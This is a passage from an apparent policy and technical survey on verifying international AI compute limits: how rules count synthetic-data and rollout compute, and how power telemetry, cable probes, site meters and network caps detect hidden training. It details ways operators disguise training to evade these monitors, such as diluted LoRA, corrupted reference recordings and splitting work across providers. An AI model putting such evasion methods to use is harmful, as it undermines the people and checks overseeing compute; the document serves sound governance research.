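Under an inference-only rule, inspectors don't have to add up compute, but generating synthetic data with approved models remains legal, and the amounts could be very large. At the 10% of peak speed assumed earlier, 10,000 H100s running a model with 200 billion active parameters would generate about 78 trillion tokens in a year, five times the training text of DeepSeek-V3. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) considers a stricter version that would require American companies to use all their compute to serve outside customers. This would stop a company from generating data for itself while the rule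 was in force, but the group warns that companies might generate data in advance and store it.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a cap on the share of compute that a company spends on making AI more capable. The company would log the chip-hours of every job, sort the jobs by purpose and publish the shares, perhaps every two weeks, for an independent auditor to check. Capabilities work includes training, experiments, generating or filtering data, and any internal inference that supports these. The company would log rollouts as internal inference and count them towards the cap if they help make a model more capable, even though they involve no backward pass. Customer requests also count if the company later trains on the results. In one example disclosure, 64% of compute goes to capabilities research and development and another 2% to customer requests that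 feed back into training, for a capabilities share of 66%.

Of the four rules, this one deals with synthetic data and rollouts most directly. But it requires inspectors to judge what compute is being used for, and Dean and Larsen admit that they have no precise definition of capabilities work. A fixed share also lets a company do more of this work every time it buys chips. On their blog, Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build better AI systems, by a year. They expect that the delay would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and would use the year to put a more durable policy in place.

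If the rule is a list of approved models, inspectors have to check which weights produced each output. Cryptographic proofs may eventually help. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes FlashProve, a system that lets a company commit to a model and then prove that each response came from it. The proof doesn't show what the response is for, so an approved teacher model could still generate training data without breaking the rule. If the list covers every model that runs on declared chips, it also rules out training, since the first update creates an unlisted model. If it covers only models in public use, a developer can train first and apply for approval afterwards. The regulator could then demand the model's history, including where its data came from. Ansari gives a reason for caution about enforcement: of 20 ways to govern AI at the point of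 use, 15 already have commercial technology behind them, but none is adequate against a highly capable state that runs the models itself.

### How existing laws count

Governments already use compute thresholds to trigger reporting and safety duties rather than to forbid models. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 required companies to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It didn't specify whether the operations used to generate synthetic data or rollouts counted towards the total, and President Trump rescinded it in January 2025.

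Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP in total. The company must then notify the Commission, evaluate the model, address systemic risks and report serious incidents. Recital 111, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, counts the compute used for all activities and methods intended to enhance the model's capabilities before deployment, including synthetic data generation. It doesn't name reinforcement learning, but rollouts fit the description. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines follow the recital and also count synthetic data generation. Under these guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute.

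California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, also has a threshold of 10^26 operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. A natural reading would include rollouts, but the statute doesn't distinguish them from the updates. Because it doesn't mention synthetic data either, a developer could have good grounds for leaving out the compute used to generate text that it would have to count under EU rules.

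### A test for what counts

Erben and colleagues tried to write a test that a company could apply to any technique, including ones that don't exist yet. Under this test, the total includes only computation that directly updates the final model's parameters or creates training inputs that depend on that model's current state.

They apply the test to AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go entirely by playing against itself. Searching for each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP, while training on the result took about 10^11. Counting only the training updates would miss more than 99% of the compute. The search counts because the positions came from the program's own current play and would be much less useful to a different model. By the same reasoning, rollouts from a language model in training count.

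Erben and colleagues don't count synthetic text, because any developer can reuse it, much like human-written text. They add that an auditor would struggle to tell whether a data set contains synthetic text, let alone which model wrote it. The UN Scientific Advisory Board is more optimistic and lists the origin of training data among the things that inspectors can verify now or in the near future. Whether they can probably depends largely on whether they have the operator's generation records or only the finished text. Erben and colleagues also acknowledge that recital 111 supports counting synthetic text. Their study doesn't represent the Commission's position, so a company that relied on the exclusion would be taking a legal risk.

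The line between rollouts and reusable text is also less clear than AlphaGo Zero suggests. Erben and colleagues examine how the developers of Tülu 405B, an openly documented language model, taught it which answers people prefer. Tülu and several other models answered a set of prompts, and another model graded the answers. Erben and colleagues class all these answers as reusable, including Tülu's own, and leave them out of the total. Yet an answer that a model generates and then learns from, after grading, is very close to a rollout. An operator could argue that its rollouts are also reusable text, particularly if it saved them and trained a second model on them. Teacher models create a similar gap. Text from a teacher is exempt, but the probabilities it assigns to possible answers count, so a developer could lower its official total by training the student on the teacher's text instead.

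Companies would also not have to track in detail techniques that together use less than 20% of training compute, and they could leave out abandoned experiments. This is reasonable for the study's purpose of picking out the 10 to 20 most advanced models for closer scrutiny. But under a treaty that forbids models above the threshold, an operator would have a strong incentive to use the full 20% allowance.

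Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, propose seven principles for counting compute, without taking a position on where thresholds should lie. The principles aim to reduce opportunities for gaming, avoid discouraging responsible risk mitigation, and let different companies and countries count in the same way. These aims can conflict. If safety work counted towards a model's compute allowance, developers might do less of it, which is an argument for exempting it. But Erben and colleagues advise against exempting safety-oriented training, because it is hard to separate from capabilities work and can itself make a model more capable. A narrow exemption for tests whose results are never used in training would partly address both concerns, although an auditor would then have to track how the results were used.

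### A teacher and a student

Suppose a treaty caps the training of any model at 2 × 10^24 FLOP. An operator uses a teacher model with 200 billion active parameters to generate 5 trillion tokens, which takes 2 × 10^24 FLOP at 2 FLOP per parameter per token. The operator discards half the text and trains a student with 100 billion parameters on the other 2.5 trillion tokens, which takes 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP at 6 FLOP per parameter per token. The student's training run complies with the cap, but generation and training together take 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, which exceeds it.

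The table shows how the total changes with the counting rule. For the last row, we assume the operator originally trained the teacher on 10 trillion tokens.

| What counts | Total FLOP | Within the cap? |
|---|---|---|
| The student's training | 1.5 × 10^24 | Yes |
| The same, plus generation of the text the student used | 2.5 × 10^24 | No |
| The student's training, plus all generation | 3.5 × 10^24 | No |
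| The same, plus the teacher's own training | 15.5 × 10^24 | No |

The test by Erben and colleagues gives the figure in the top row, because the student learns from reusable text. If the student had generated the 5 trillion tokens itself as rollouts, generation would have taken only 1 × 10^24 FLOP, because the student is half the teacher's size. But that compute would have counted, and the total of 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP would have exceeded the cap. Under this test, an operator would therefore do better to generate the tokens with the larger model, even though that takes more compute.

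If a rule counts only the text that the student used, an operator that generates a hundred candidate answers and keeps the best uses up no more of its allowance than one that generates a single answer. Filtering is one way developers turn compute into better data, so a cap meant to track ability should include the discarded text.

Counting the teacher's own training is harder to justify, because it would put every student of a large existing model over the cap, however small the student. Erben and colleagues point out that nobody can reliably convert the compute behind one model into an improvement in another, and for frozen teachers they would count inference at most. But if the teacher's training is left out, a student can acquire some of the abilities that took 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP to create with a fraction of that compute.

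Under an inference-only rule, the operator of the same project could legally generate all 5 trillion tokens with an approved teacher and would break the rule only when it began to train the student. A cap on the capabilities share, measured in chip-hours, would cover both stages. On H100s at the speeds assumed earlier (10% of peak for generating, 40% for training), the teacher needs about 5.6 million chip-hours and the student about 1.05 million. An operator with 20,000 H100s has 43.2 million chip-hours in 90 days. The project would use 15.4% of them, just over a 15% cap, while training alone would use 2.4%.

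### Data that several models share

Suppose the operator trains four such students on the same text. Charging all of the generation to each student would record 8 × 10^24 FLOP, four times what the chips actually performed. Dividing it equally would charge each student 0.5 × 10^24, bringing each one's total to exactly 2 × 10^24, and all four would comply. But an operator could then bring a student under the cap by training a few small models that it didn't need. The shares would also change whenever somebody reused the data, so a model that broke the cap in March might comply by June. If only the first student were charged, the operator could train a throwaway model first.

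A cap per model uses compute as a stand-in for ability, and a student model learns as much from a text when other students also train on it. The most sensible choice for such a cap is therefore to count the full compute used to generate the text towards every student. California's SB 53 already treats shared base models this way, counting the original training run towards each model that a developer derives from it. An auditor measuring how an operator used its chips over a year should instead count the generation once, when it happens. Consistent with this distinction, when a developer merges several specialised models, Erben and colleagues count the shared base model once and add the separate training of each branch, because all of it went into a single final model.

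Full charging requires records that stay with the data. A developer that buys text or downloads a public data set may not know how much compute went into it. Drafters could set a default compute charge per token for text of unknown origin, but they would have to decide how to treat ordinary web pages, since models now write some of them.

### Work split among providers

Many developers rent their chips from cloud companies, which know how much compute each customer uses. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) recommends measuring this even where nobody can tell what kind of work the customer is doing, because no single job can use more than the customer's total. A customer that had used less than 2 × 10^24 FLOP in total could not have broken the cap in the example with that provider's chips, but it might have an account with another provider.

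*Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) compares this to breaking up bank transfers to stay below reporting limits. A developer can train in stages, using a different account or provider for each and carrying the partly trained weights from one to the next. It can train at several providers at once and periodically combine the updates. It can also disguise the work, for example by adding fake internet traffic so that training looks like inference. Seferis and Fist consider training in stages the most straightforward and affordable method, since it changes the logistics but very little of the technical work.

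Seferis and Fist conclude that regulators could probably detect all this. They assume that fewer than ten cloud companies can host frontier training, and that these companies record each job's hardware, duration and network traffic, verify their customers' identities, and report large jobs to one another or to a central body. They also assume that the developer wants to finish within about 18 months. If detection forced it to spread the work over three years or more, they would count that as success, because the rest of the field would have moved on. Shared reporting exists only in part, and the main obstacle is political, because the United States, the EU and China would have to coordinate. European regulators could do little alone, since Erben and colleagues estimate that around 75% of data centres are outside Europe.

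Synthetic data offers an easier way to split the work. The operator in the example could run the teacher at one provider and train the student at another. The first provider would send the second about 10 terabytes of text (at four bytes per token), with no half-trained weights or updates, and the teacher's job really would be inference. Neither provider would see more than 2 × 10^24 FLOP. The providers could add up the two jobs by pooling their records, but only if they had to report inference as well as training. The operator could also pay another company to generate the data. The AI Futures Project raises this possibility for both synthetic data and rollouts. Its best guess at a remedy is for developers to agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on data from their customers.

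An operator might instead spread a training run over several undeclared sites. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* argues that this would be very unlikely to stay secret, partly because inspectors who found one site might be able to trace its connections to the rest. A hidden site that received one delivery of finished text, instead of constant updates, would leave much less evidence linking it to the place that generated the text.

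### Inference-only first, or verified training

Researchers disagree about which rule to build tools for first. Plan A starts with the inference-only rule and moves to verified training later. In *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, Lui (2026) sees growing interest in this order among people who work on compute verification.

The main argument for it is simplicity. With no total to add up, nobody has to agree on how to count generated or shared data. Governments might also need the tools at short notice. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, points out in the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification* that they aren't ready, so a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down. With working tools, the data centres could turn back on and serve customers, which would make a treaty less costly. The AI Futures Project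 similarly expects that, without preparation, countries might have to switch off most of their chips for a time.

In an article published on 1 December 2026, Lui warns against relying entirely or mostly on inference-only verification, both technically and politically. She doesn't call it useless or want work on it to stop, nor does she advocate moving directly to training verification, which means checking that training stays within agreed restrictions, such as a FLOP limit. She considers training verification arguably more demanding technically, but it would allow some training to continue.

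Being able to verify rules narrower than a complete halt to training is a considerable political advantage. Without that ability, governments have little but a halt to offer one another, and some potential supporters want something narrower. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, would set thresholds for particular kinds of automated AI research that pose severe risks. If a company crossed one, policy would encourage it to move compute and staff to safety research or to wider use of existing AI, while other development continued. Inspectors couldn't check such an arrangement with tools that only detect whether training has happened. A strict inference-only rule would also prevent a developer from retraining a model to repair a dangerous flaw.

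Some advocates think limits on training could be verified without waiting for new devices. *An international AI slowdown is ready whenever politicians* proposes giving American and Chinese inspectors broad physical access to AI companies and letting them read the companies' communications, code and computing records. The inspectors could then probably enforce limits on post-training or a ban on autonomous AI research. If this is right, it matters less that inference-only verification is technically simple. But each government would have to let its main rival watch its leading companies at work, a far larger concession than allowing a sealed device on a cable.

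Both approaches need a reliable account of how all the chips are being used. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that nearly every limit on the inputs to AI research depends on such an account, because a company can evade the limit by doing forbidden work on chips that nobody monitors effectively. A company could evade an inference-only rule in the same way, so the account is worth producing whichever rule comes first.

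Inference-only verification looks like the better first target for a pause that has to begin soon. It becomes less satisfactory the longer the pause lasts, because operators could legally use approved models to generate training text throughout, and might have tens of trillions of tokens ready when training resumed. Unless governments had agreed by then how to count the compute used to generate that text, a FLOP cap on the first new models could leave out more than half of the compute behind them.

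## Classifying workloads from power and telemetry

An inspector enforcing an inference-only rule has to find out whether a chip is ever used for training. A cap on FLOP also requires knowing how much computation the chip did. The operator's records may answer both questions, but the inspector needs a physical measurement to check them against. Electricity use is the obvious candidate because every operation on a chip consumes power, and an inspector can measure it without reading any weights, data or code.

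### What training does to a chip's power draw

Training on a given text takes about three times as many FLOP as a forward pass alone, and roughly three times the energy. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, treat this as a constraint that no disguise can remove, because an operator who skips the extra work is no longer changing the weights. The constraint is of limited use in practice because someone reading a meter doesn't know how much text the chip processed. A high reading may mean training on a little text or inference on a lot of it. Rahman and Tajdari also compared the ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic in training with that in 286 other configurations on an H100, and in 101 of them (35%) the ratio fell within the range for training.

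The shape of the power draw over time is more distinctive. *LLM-PowerTrace* (2026), a dataset of power recordings, includes recordings of fine-tuning, or further training of an existing model. Each training cycle contains several short, high-power forward passes, each followed by a longer and more uneven backward pass, and ends with the optimizer update. When the software saves a copy of the model, computation largely pauses and power falls to a low plateau. During inference, the chip first reads the whole prompt at once, in a burst of heavy arithmetic called prefill, then generates the answer token by token, which is called decode. In steady serving, power swings between the levels of these two phases without the deep, regular drops seen in fine-tuning.

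On a single chip, the clearest sign of training is a dip in power during the optimizer update. The update reads and writes a lot of memory but does little arithmetic, so the processor spends most of that time waiting. When many chips train together, their power also rises and falls in sync, because they all compute and then all exchange gradients, which draws less power. In a large run, this cycle repeats about once a second.

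### Counters inside the chip

Nvidia's chips already report their power draw, temperature, clock speeds, memory use and data traffic, with almost no effect on the work they are running. Rahman, of MIRI, and Tajdari, of the University of Virginia, recorded nine such measurements once a second during 1,404 runs on nine chip models, from a laptop chip to the B200. Of these runs, 867 were training, 352 were inference and 185 were something else, such as cryptocurrency mining, video rendering or idling. In 421 of the training runs, the researchers disguised the work.

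They then built a classifier in which 400 decision trees vote on whether each 30-second window of readings shows training. It labelled 98.2% of windows correctly and wrongly flagged about 3% of those without training. It was more than 99% accurate on types of chip that the researchers had left out when fitting it.

In each of five rounds, the researchers designed new disguises to evade the current classifier and then refitted it with examples of them. Once the classifier had been fitted to examples of a disguise, it detected that disguise every time. A harder test left one family of disguises out of the fitting data and measured how often the classifier still detected it.

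| Category of disguise | Detection of families left out of the fitting data |
|---|---|
| Manipulating how busy the chip looks | 59–100% |
| Reducing memory use | 98% |
| Imitating other workloads | 99–100% |
| Presenting training as inference | 87–100% |
| Combinations of methods | 98–100% |
| Spreading the work over several chips | 99.6–100% |
| Designed with knowledge of the classifier's internals | 43% and 87% |

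The lowest figure, 43%, is for a disguise based on low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. Rahman and Tajdari conclude that the inspector has the advantage, especially when training uses several chips, because the traffic between them gives the classifier more information. This result is encouraging for large runs, but their largest tests used only eight chips in one server. The evidence is weaker for small fine-tuning jobs, and an operator needs only one disguise that the inspector has not anticipated.

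All these results assume that the counter readings are genuine. But the readings reach the inspector through software that the operator controls, so the operator could invent them or replay old ones from a permitted job. Rahman and Tajdari therefore say that a working system would need a tamper-proof way to read the counters, signed messages to the inspector, and proof that the monitoring software is the version the inspector approved. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) looks for signals that don't depend on trusted hardware, such as how long a chip takes to solve a set problem. It offers them as a supplement to cryptographic proof of what a machine is running.

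Measuring power outside the chip can also reveal activity that the chip's counters leave out. Rahman and Tajdari compared the chip's reported power with a meter reading at the wall socket for 49 workloads on a desktop computer. With ordinary AI work, the whole computer drew 68 to 80 watts more than the chip reported. Four of the disguises kept the computer's main processor busy, which widened the gap to 180 to 230 watts.

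### A probe on the power cable

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) took the measurement out of the operator's control. They clamped a coil around the cables supplying power to one H200 chip. The coil picks up the magnetic field of the current, so it needs no software on the machine. An inspector would own the probe, but would need physical access to install it and a way to protect it from tampering.

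The researchers recorded 930 five-second traces of ordinary work at ten million samples a second. The traces covered 25 tasks unrelated to AI and 17 open models of 4 to 21 billion parameters, each doing inference and three kinds of training. The classifier sorted traces into training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, even for models left out of the fitting data. Always guessing "training" would have scored 55%. Nearly all of the signal lies below 20,000 cycles per second, and accuracy was still about 95% when the sampling rate was cut by a factor of 256.

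Another 680 traces, in four categories, contained training disguised as inference. As in the study of counters, the classifier had to detect each category without having been given examples of it.

| Category of disguise | Detection without examples of it |
|---|---|
| Altered optimizer update | 100% |
| Throttling | 100% |
| Dilution with inference | 99–100% |
| Diluted LoRA | 48–88% |
| Diluted LoRA, with an added test for the update's dip | 98–100% |

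The added test relabels a trace as training if it contains a brief, deep dip in power with the frequencies typical of an optimizer update. Gargiulo and Kulp set its threshold just high enough that it relabelled none of their ordinary inference or non-AI traces. Disguising training also slowed it by 28% to 69% on the four models for which they report the slowdown.

The dip seems to be a strong sign of training, but the experiment's conditions favoured it. Every ordinary training trace contained at least one complete update, and a short recording made between updates would have missed the dip. All the measurements came from one chip. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) later tested two classifiers published by Gargiulo and Kulp on new recordings from an H200. The one fitted with disguised examples labelled every window of ordinary prefill as training.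 The other wrongly flagged only 2.4% of prefill but completely missed one hidden training run. So a classifier can do well on its own test data and still fail on inference that someone else has set up slightly differently.

### Recording permitted work instead

Kimpson's own monitor learns what the operator's permitted work looks like and flags anything else, so there is no need to anticipate how training might be disguised. Scher and Thiergart suggested this approach in their *Mechanisms* report, but Kimpson found no earlier experiment testing it with sensors outside the chip.

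The experiment used 23.4 hours of recordings of electrical current from one H200 running a small language model with 168 million parameters. Kimpson fitted the monitor to recordings of the chip generating text, reading prompts and sitting idle. The monitor scores each five-second window by how much it differs from these recordings. Kimpson then used a second set of recordings of permitted work to set the threshold at the score that 95% of their windows stayed below. An alarm starts when three of five consecutive windows exceed the threshold.

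The test day contained 188 complete episodes of training hidden among inference, lasting from five seconds to four minutes. The monitor detected all of them, with a median delay of three seconds, though an alarm was already on when 47 of them began. Kimpson counted these 47 as detected after checking that the monitor raised few flags between episodes.

The monitor raised one false alarm during 8.8 hours of permitted work, but the chip was running inference for only about 28 minutes of that time and was idle for the rest. The monitor raised no alarms during inference, but 28 minutes is too short to rule out a rate of up to about six false alarms an hour, which would be unmanageable at a site with thousands of chips.

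An alarm from this monitor means the chip did something undeclared, but not necessarily training. The monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time on harmless work unrelated to AI, such as plain matrix arithmetic. It also flagged every window of a run that computed weight updates and then discarded them, so no model learned anything. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear inspections, which starts an investigation but doesn't establish a violation.

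### Loud failures, silent failures and positive controls

The monitor depends entirely on its reference, the recordings of permitted work that define what is normal. Kimpson changed the reference in several ways to find out how it could fail. When the reference contained only text generation, the monitor's alarm was on for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle. The monitor is useless in this state, but the inspector can tell at once that something is wrong.

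A silent failure is much more dangerous, because the monitor misses hidden training and raises no false alarms during permitted work. Kimpson produced one by including idle time in the recordings used to set the threshold but not in those used to define normal work. Idle windows then scored high and pushed the threshold above the scores of hidden training, so the monitor missed all 188 episodes and raised no false alarms. An honest mistake could cause the same failure.

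An operator could also cause a silent failure deliberately by training while the inspector records the reference. The threshold is the score that 95% of the reference windows stay below, so training in about 5% of them is enough to raise it. In one test, adding 18 windows of training to 340 windows of permitted work reduced detection of one hidden run to zero.

Inspectors can look for such failures with a positive control, in which they run a workload they know is training and check that the monitor flags it. With the reference that mishandled idle time, the monitor flagged only 0.17% of ordinary training windows, compared with 100% when it was working properly, so a single control run would have exposed the problem. But the same test would not have revealed that the operator had corrupted the other reference. With that reference, the monitor still flagged more than 99% of ordinary training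 but missed the hidden run, because disguised training looks much more like inference than ordinary training does.

A useful control therefore has to resemble permitted work as closely as any training an operator might hide would. This brings back some of the difficulty the method was supposed to avoid, because inspectors still need examples of disguised training to test the monitor, even though they don't need them to build it.

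They also need to be present when the reference is recorded and to spread the recordings over several days. In a rough check, references made from a few minutes of text generation on one day wrongly flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days. The reference also has to include every kind of permitted work. Kimpson had only three kinds, all from one small model, while a commercial site may serve dozens of models under constantly changing demand. Nobody has yet tested how large a reference such a site would need.

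### One meter for the whole site

Metering a building's power supply would be much simpler than installing a probe on every chip. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested whether such a meter could detect the rhythm of large training runs. Inference has no such steady rhythm, because requests keep joining and leaving the batch. But the rhythm of training drifts as chips slow down or networks become congested, so tests that look for one fixed frequency fail.

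Their detector uses a method from sonar and the search for gravitational waves. It cuts five minutes of readings into overlapping 16-second frames, measures how strong each frequency is in every frame, and finds the strongest path through the frames that changes frequency only slowly. It detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs with a false-alarm rate of 1%. This required a meter that took at least two readings a second and averaged each over no more than half a second. At one reading a second, detection fell to 33%. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) reports consistent results from further up the power grid.

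The team also tried eight categories of disguise at 46 settings in total, and detection stayed at 95% or more in 43 of them. The strongest disguise they found hid 73% of five-minute windows, but over a whole day the detector still caught 87% of the runs that used it, at a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per run. Most of the remaining 13% would have escaped this test however long the meter ran. In a trial on a very small model, training the model equally well with this disguise took 93% more compute.

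The study used only simulated power readings. The training part of the simulation is based on published measurements of real data centres, but the team devised the inference part and hasn't checked it against real readings. A compliant site could also trigger the detector, since other regular workloads, such as large batches of inference, can have a similar rhythm. Data centres may install batteries to smooth their demand on the grid, which could flatten the rhythm before it reached the meter. Inspectors would then need another meter between the batteries and the chips.

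### How much hidden work a power reading can exclude

Enforcing a FLOP cap requires estimating how much computation is hidden. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) calculates how much undeclared computation a chip could do without its total energy use looking suspicious.

The energy that a chip uses is the sum of what its declared work, any hidden work and overheads such as idle power require. An inspector who knows only the total has to allow for uncertainty about each part. The energy per operation depends on the number format, the values being multiplied and the voltage. On the A100, an older Nvidia chip, 16-bit operations took between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules each (a picojoule is a trillionth of a joule). If the declared work was at the low end of this range, hidden work could use the difference, and the total would still be plausible for honest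 work. This gives a first limit:

hidden operations ≤ (range of energy for the declared work + range of energy for overheads) / energy per hidden operation

The hidden work must also fit into the time that the declared work leaves free. The lower of the two limits applies.

Kimpson and colleagues express hidden work as a percentage of what the chip could do in the whole period at its declared number format. In the worst case, declared work uses 42% of that capacity. Uncertainty about the energy used by declared work could conceal hidden work equal to 90% of capacity, and uncertainty about overheads could conceal another 26%, for a total of 116%. The time available also allows 116%, because the chip is free for 58% of the period and can do 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones. A power reading alone therefore cannot rule out hidden work that exceeds the chip's full capacity at the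 declared format.

The calculation assumes that the conditions most favourable to the operator all occur at once, which may be impossible. In a laboratory test, Kimpson and colleagues hid work worth 41% of capacity. The true limit for this chip therefore lies between 41% and 116%. Further checks and assumptions reduce the upper figure.

| What the inspector knows or assumes, each row adding to the last | Hidden work that power cannot exclude |
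|---|---|
| The number format of the declared work | 116% of capacity |
| The energy use of the declared work, from re-running it at a known clock speed | 34% |
| Hidden work uses at least as much energy per operation as two tested language-model workloads | 7.1% |
| The chip was loaded and active throughout | 5.9% |

The lower figures depend on conditions that may not hold. Re-running the declared work helps only if the inspector knows the chip's clock speed; otherwise, the limit stays at about 100%. No method of confirming the clock speed is ready for use. The last two rows also depend on assumptions about what a cheating operator would do. The measurements came from the built-in energy counters on A100s, and the team offers no version for a whole site. If 5.9% did hold across 10,000 chips, the work of 590 chips could go undetected, far more than the 16 that the MIRI draft allows to go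 undeclared.

All these figures also assume that the declared work really took place, which a power meter cannot confirm.

### What the detectors would make of rollouts

None of these studies includes reinforcement-learning rollouts or synthetic-data generation as a workload class. Rahman and Tajdari's inference runs covered language models, image classification, speech recognition and image generation. Gargiulo and Kulp's inference class consisted only of reading text, so the models never generated a token. Kimpson recorded generation, but only as ordinary serving by one small model. The data-centre simulation contained only training, fine-tuning and serving. Any conclusion about rollouts therefore has to come from how reinforcement learning works and from power measurements made for other reasons.

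Machines that generate rollouts run the same software as commercial inference, and Gao and colleagues note that a company's rollout and customer-serving teams often work on that software together. A detector that looks for backward passes and weight updates would therefore probably classify a machine that only generates rollouts as doing inference.

*The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) examines the energy used to develop Olmo 3, a family of open models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. It describes the machines that generated rollouts as "functionally identical to large-scale inference deployment". For the larger reasoning model, each generating chip drew an estimated 600 watts, while each training chip drew only 130 to 220 because it spent about three quarters of its time waiting for rollouts. An inspector who expected training to draw the most power would have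 picked out the generating chips instead.

The same project used about 4.9 million chip-hours on a supercomputer to generate synthetic data, compared with 1.5 million for all the final training runs. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the supercomputer's chips were slower. Still, making the models involved a very large amount of computation that a detector built to find training wouldn't be expected to flag.

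If the training chips are declared, however, a probe or trustworthy counters on each one should pick up the bursts of backward passes between the waits, since Kimpson's monitor detected episodes as short as five seconds.

The updates would be harder to detect with a single meter for the whole site. Generation accounted for 87% of the energy in the final stages of training Olmo's larger reasoning model, which leaves at most 13% for the updates. In a simulation, Kimpson and colleagues detected training every time, even when it made up only 20% of the computing load, but they didn't test smaller shares. They also assumed that training ran continuously, not in bursts. If the updates happen at an undeclared site, no meter at the declared one can detect them.

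Machines that generate rollouts might still show signs that they are part of a training run. *Energy-Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (Sharma, Vegesna and Zhang, 2026) describes two ways of delivering new weights to them. In one, the machines finish all their current answers first, so power would probably fall as the last long answers finished. In the other, they stop mid-answer, load the weights, recompute the caches for everything in progress and continue. On a power trace, this might appear as a pause followed by a burst of prefill, repeated after every update. A company serving customers has little reason to replace its model's weights that often. A monitor fitted only to data from permitted inference might flag the pattern, but nobody has tested this.

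Sharma and colleagues cut energy use by up to 28%, with almost no loss of speed, by lowering the chips' clock speeds separately for generation and training. An honest operator could adopt this method just to reduce its electricity bill. The change would alter the power traces, so a monitor whose reference came from chips at their normal clock speed might raise false alarms.

Some forward passes that support training could also trigger an alarm because a classifier mistakes them for training itself. Scoring a rollout often means running a model over finished text, which resembles prefill, and one published classifier that Kimpson tried labelled all prefill as training. Large inference batches may also have a rhythm similar to that of training. An inspector who followed up such an alarm would find only forward passes, which an inference-only rule permits if the model is approved.

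The limit on hidden computation doesn't help either, because it applies only to undeclared work. An operator that generates training text with an approved model can truthfully declare the work as inference, and the energy use will match that declaration.

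## Limiting network traffic and memory

Power meters and chip counters help an inspector recognise training once it has started. Because training sends far more data between machines than inference does, a limit on network traffic would make a large training run too slow to be worthwhile, even if nobody recognised it.

### How large the difference is

Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, estimate the network traffic from training and serving DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, one update is 1.34 terabytes, and each group of chips that holds a copy of the model must both send and receive that much at every training step. With a step every ten seconds, this comes to about 270 gigabytes per second. When the model serves customers, each chip handles roughly 10,000 tokens per second at most. At two bytes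 per token, a rack of 72 chips exchanges about 1.4 megabytes per second, almost 200,000 times less than in training.

They also measured traffic between two servers with two A100 chips each. Fine-tuning produced an average of 2 to 3 gigabytes per second, compared with about 10 kilobytes per second for text inference. They concluded that a limit of 1 megabyte per second would allow inference but stop the training runs from finishing in a reasonable time.

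The monitor in this test was software on the operator's machines, so an operator could easily falsify its readings. It also took a reading only every 15 seconds, so it could miss short bursts, although a second alarm that went off when traffic exceeded 2 gigabytes in an hour partly made up for this. A separate device that limits the cable to a fixed speed would avoid both problems, as long as the chips had no other way to communicate.

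### Removing one network and capping the other

The AI Futures Project proposes that inspectors physically remove the backend network, which carries most training traffic between racks. A modern rack's frontend network is also fast enough to carry gradients, so inspectors would have to cap its bandwidth.

The cap has to leave enough bandwidth to serve customers. In *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, the analyst Joshua Clymer starts from Google's 480 trillion tokens a month and an estimate that the company had chips equivalent to 3 million H100s. That averages about 6,000 tokens a second, or around 20 kB/s, for a rack equivalent to 100 H100s. Clymer suggests a cap of 100 kB/s. Some of Google's chips were training models or idle, so a busy serving rack would need more than the average. A cap of 10 MB/s would leave much more room, including for images.

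Even the looser cap would make conventional training impractical. An update for a trillion parameters, at one byte each, is 10^12 bytes. At 10^7 bytes per second, sending it takes 10^5 seconds, or about 28 hours, so a run with 10,000 such updates would take about 32 years.

Honest operators that move key-value caches between racks during inference would have to keep each conversation within one rack. Loading a model also breaks the cap, so Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest loading approved weights through a server that the inspector trusts, which would check them before passing them on at full speed.

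Capping network traffic in and out of a rack doesn't limit training inside it. At 40% of peak speed, a rack equal to 100 H100s would reach the MIRI draft's post-training limit of 10^23 FLOP in about a month, and its limit of 10^24 FLOP for new models in under ten months. Drawing the boundary around fewer chips would help, but those chips need enough memory to hold a large model. Network limits therefore mainly defend against training runs that need many racks.

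### Training with rare, compressed updates

Engineers have been reducing the traffic that training needs for reasons unrelated to treaties, such as using chips in several places at once. The best-known method is DiLoCo, or distributed low-communication training, which *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), by a team at Google, describes and extends. Each group of chips trains its own copy of the model on its own data for a set number of steps. The groups then compare how far their copies have moved:

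outer gradient = average over all copies of (weights at the last exchange − weights now)

A second optimizer treats this average as a gradient and uses it to update the shared model, and every group continues training from the updated model. Exchanging updates every 100 steps instead of every step cuts total traffic a hundredfold. Streaming DiLoCo, a variant, sends the model in pieces at different times and keeps training during the transfer, which also removes the bursts of traffic.

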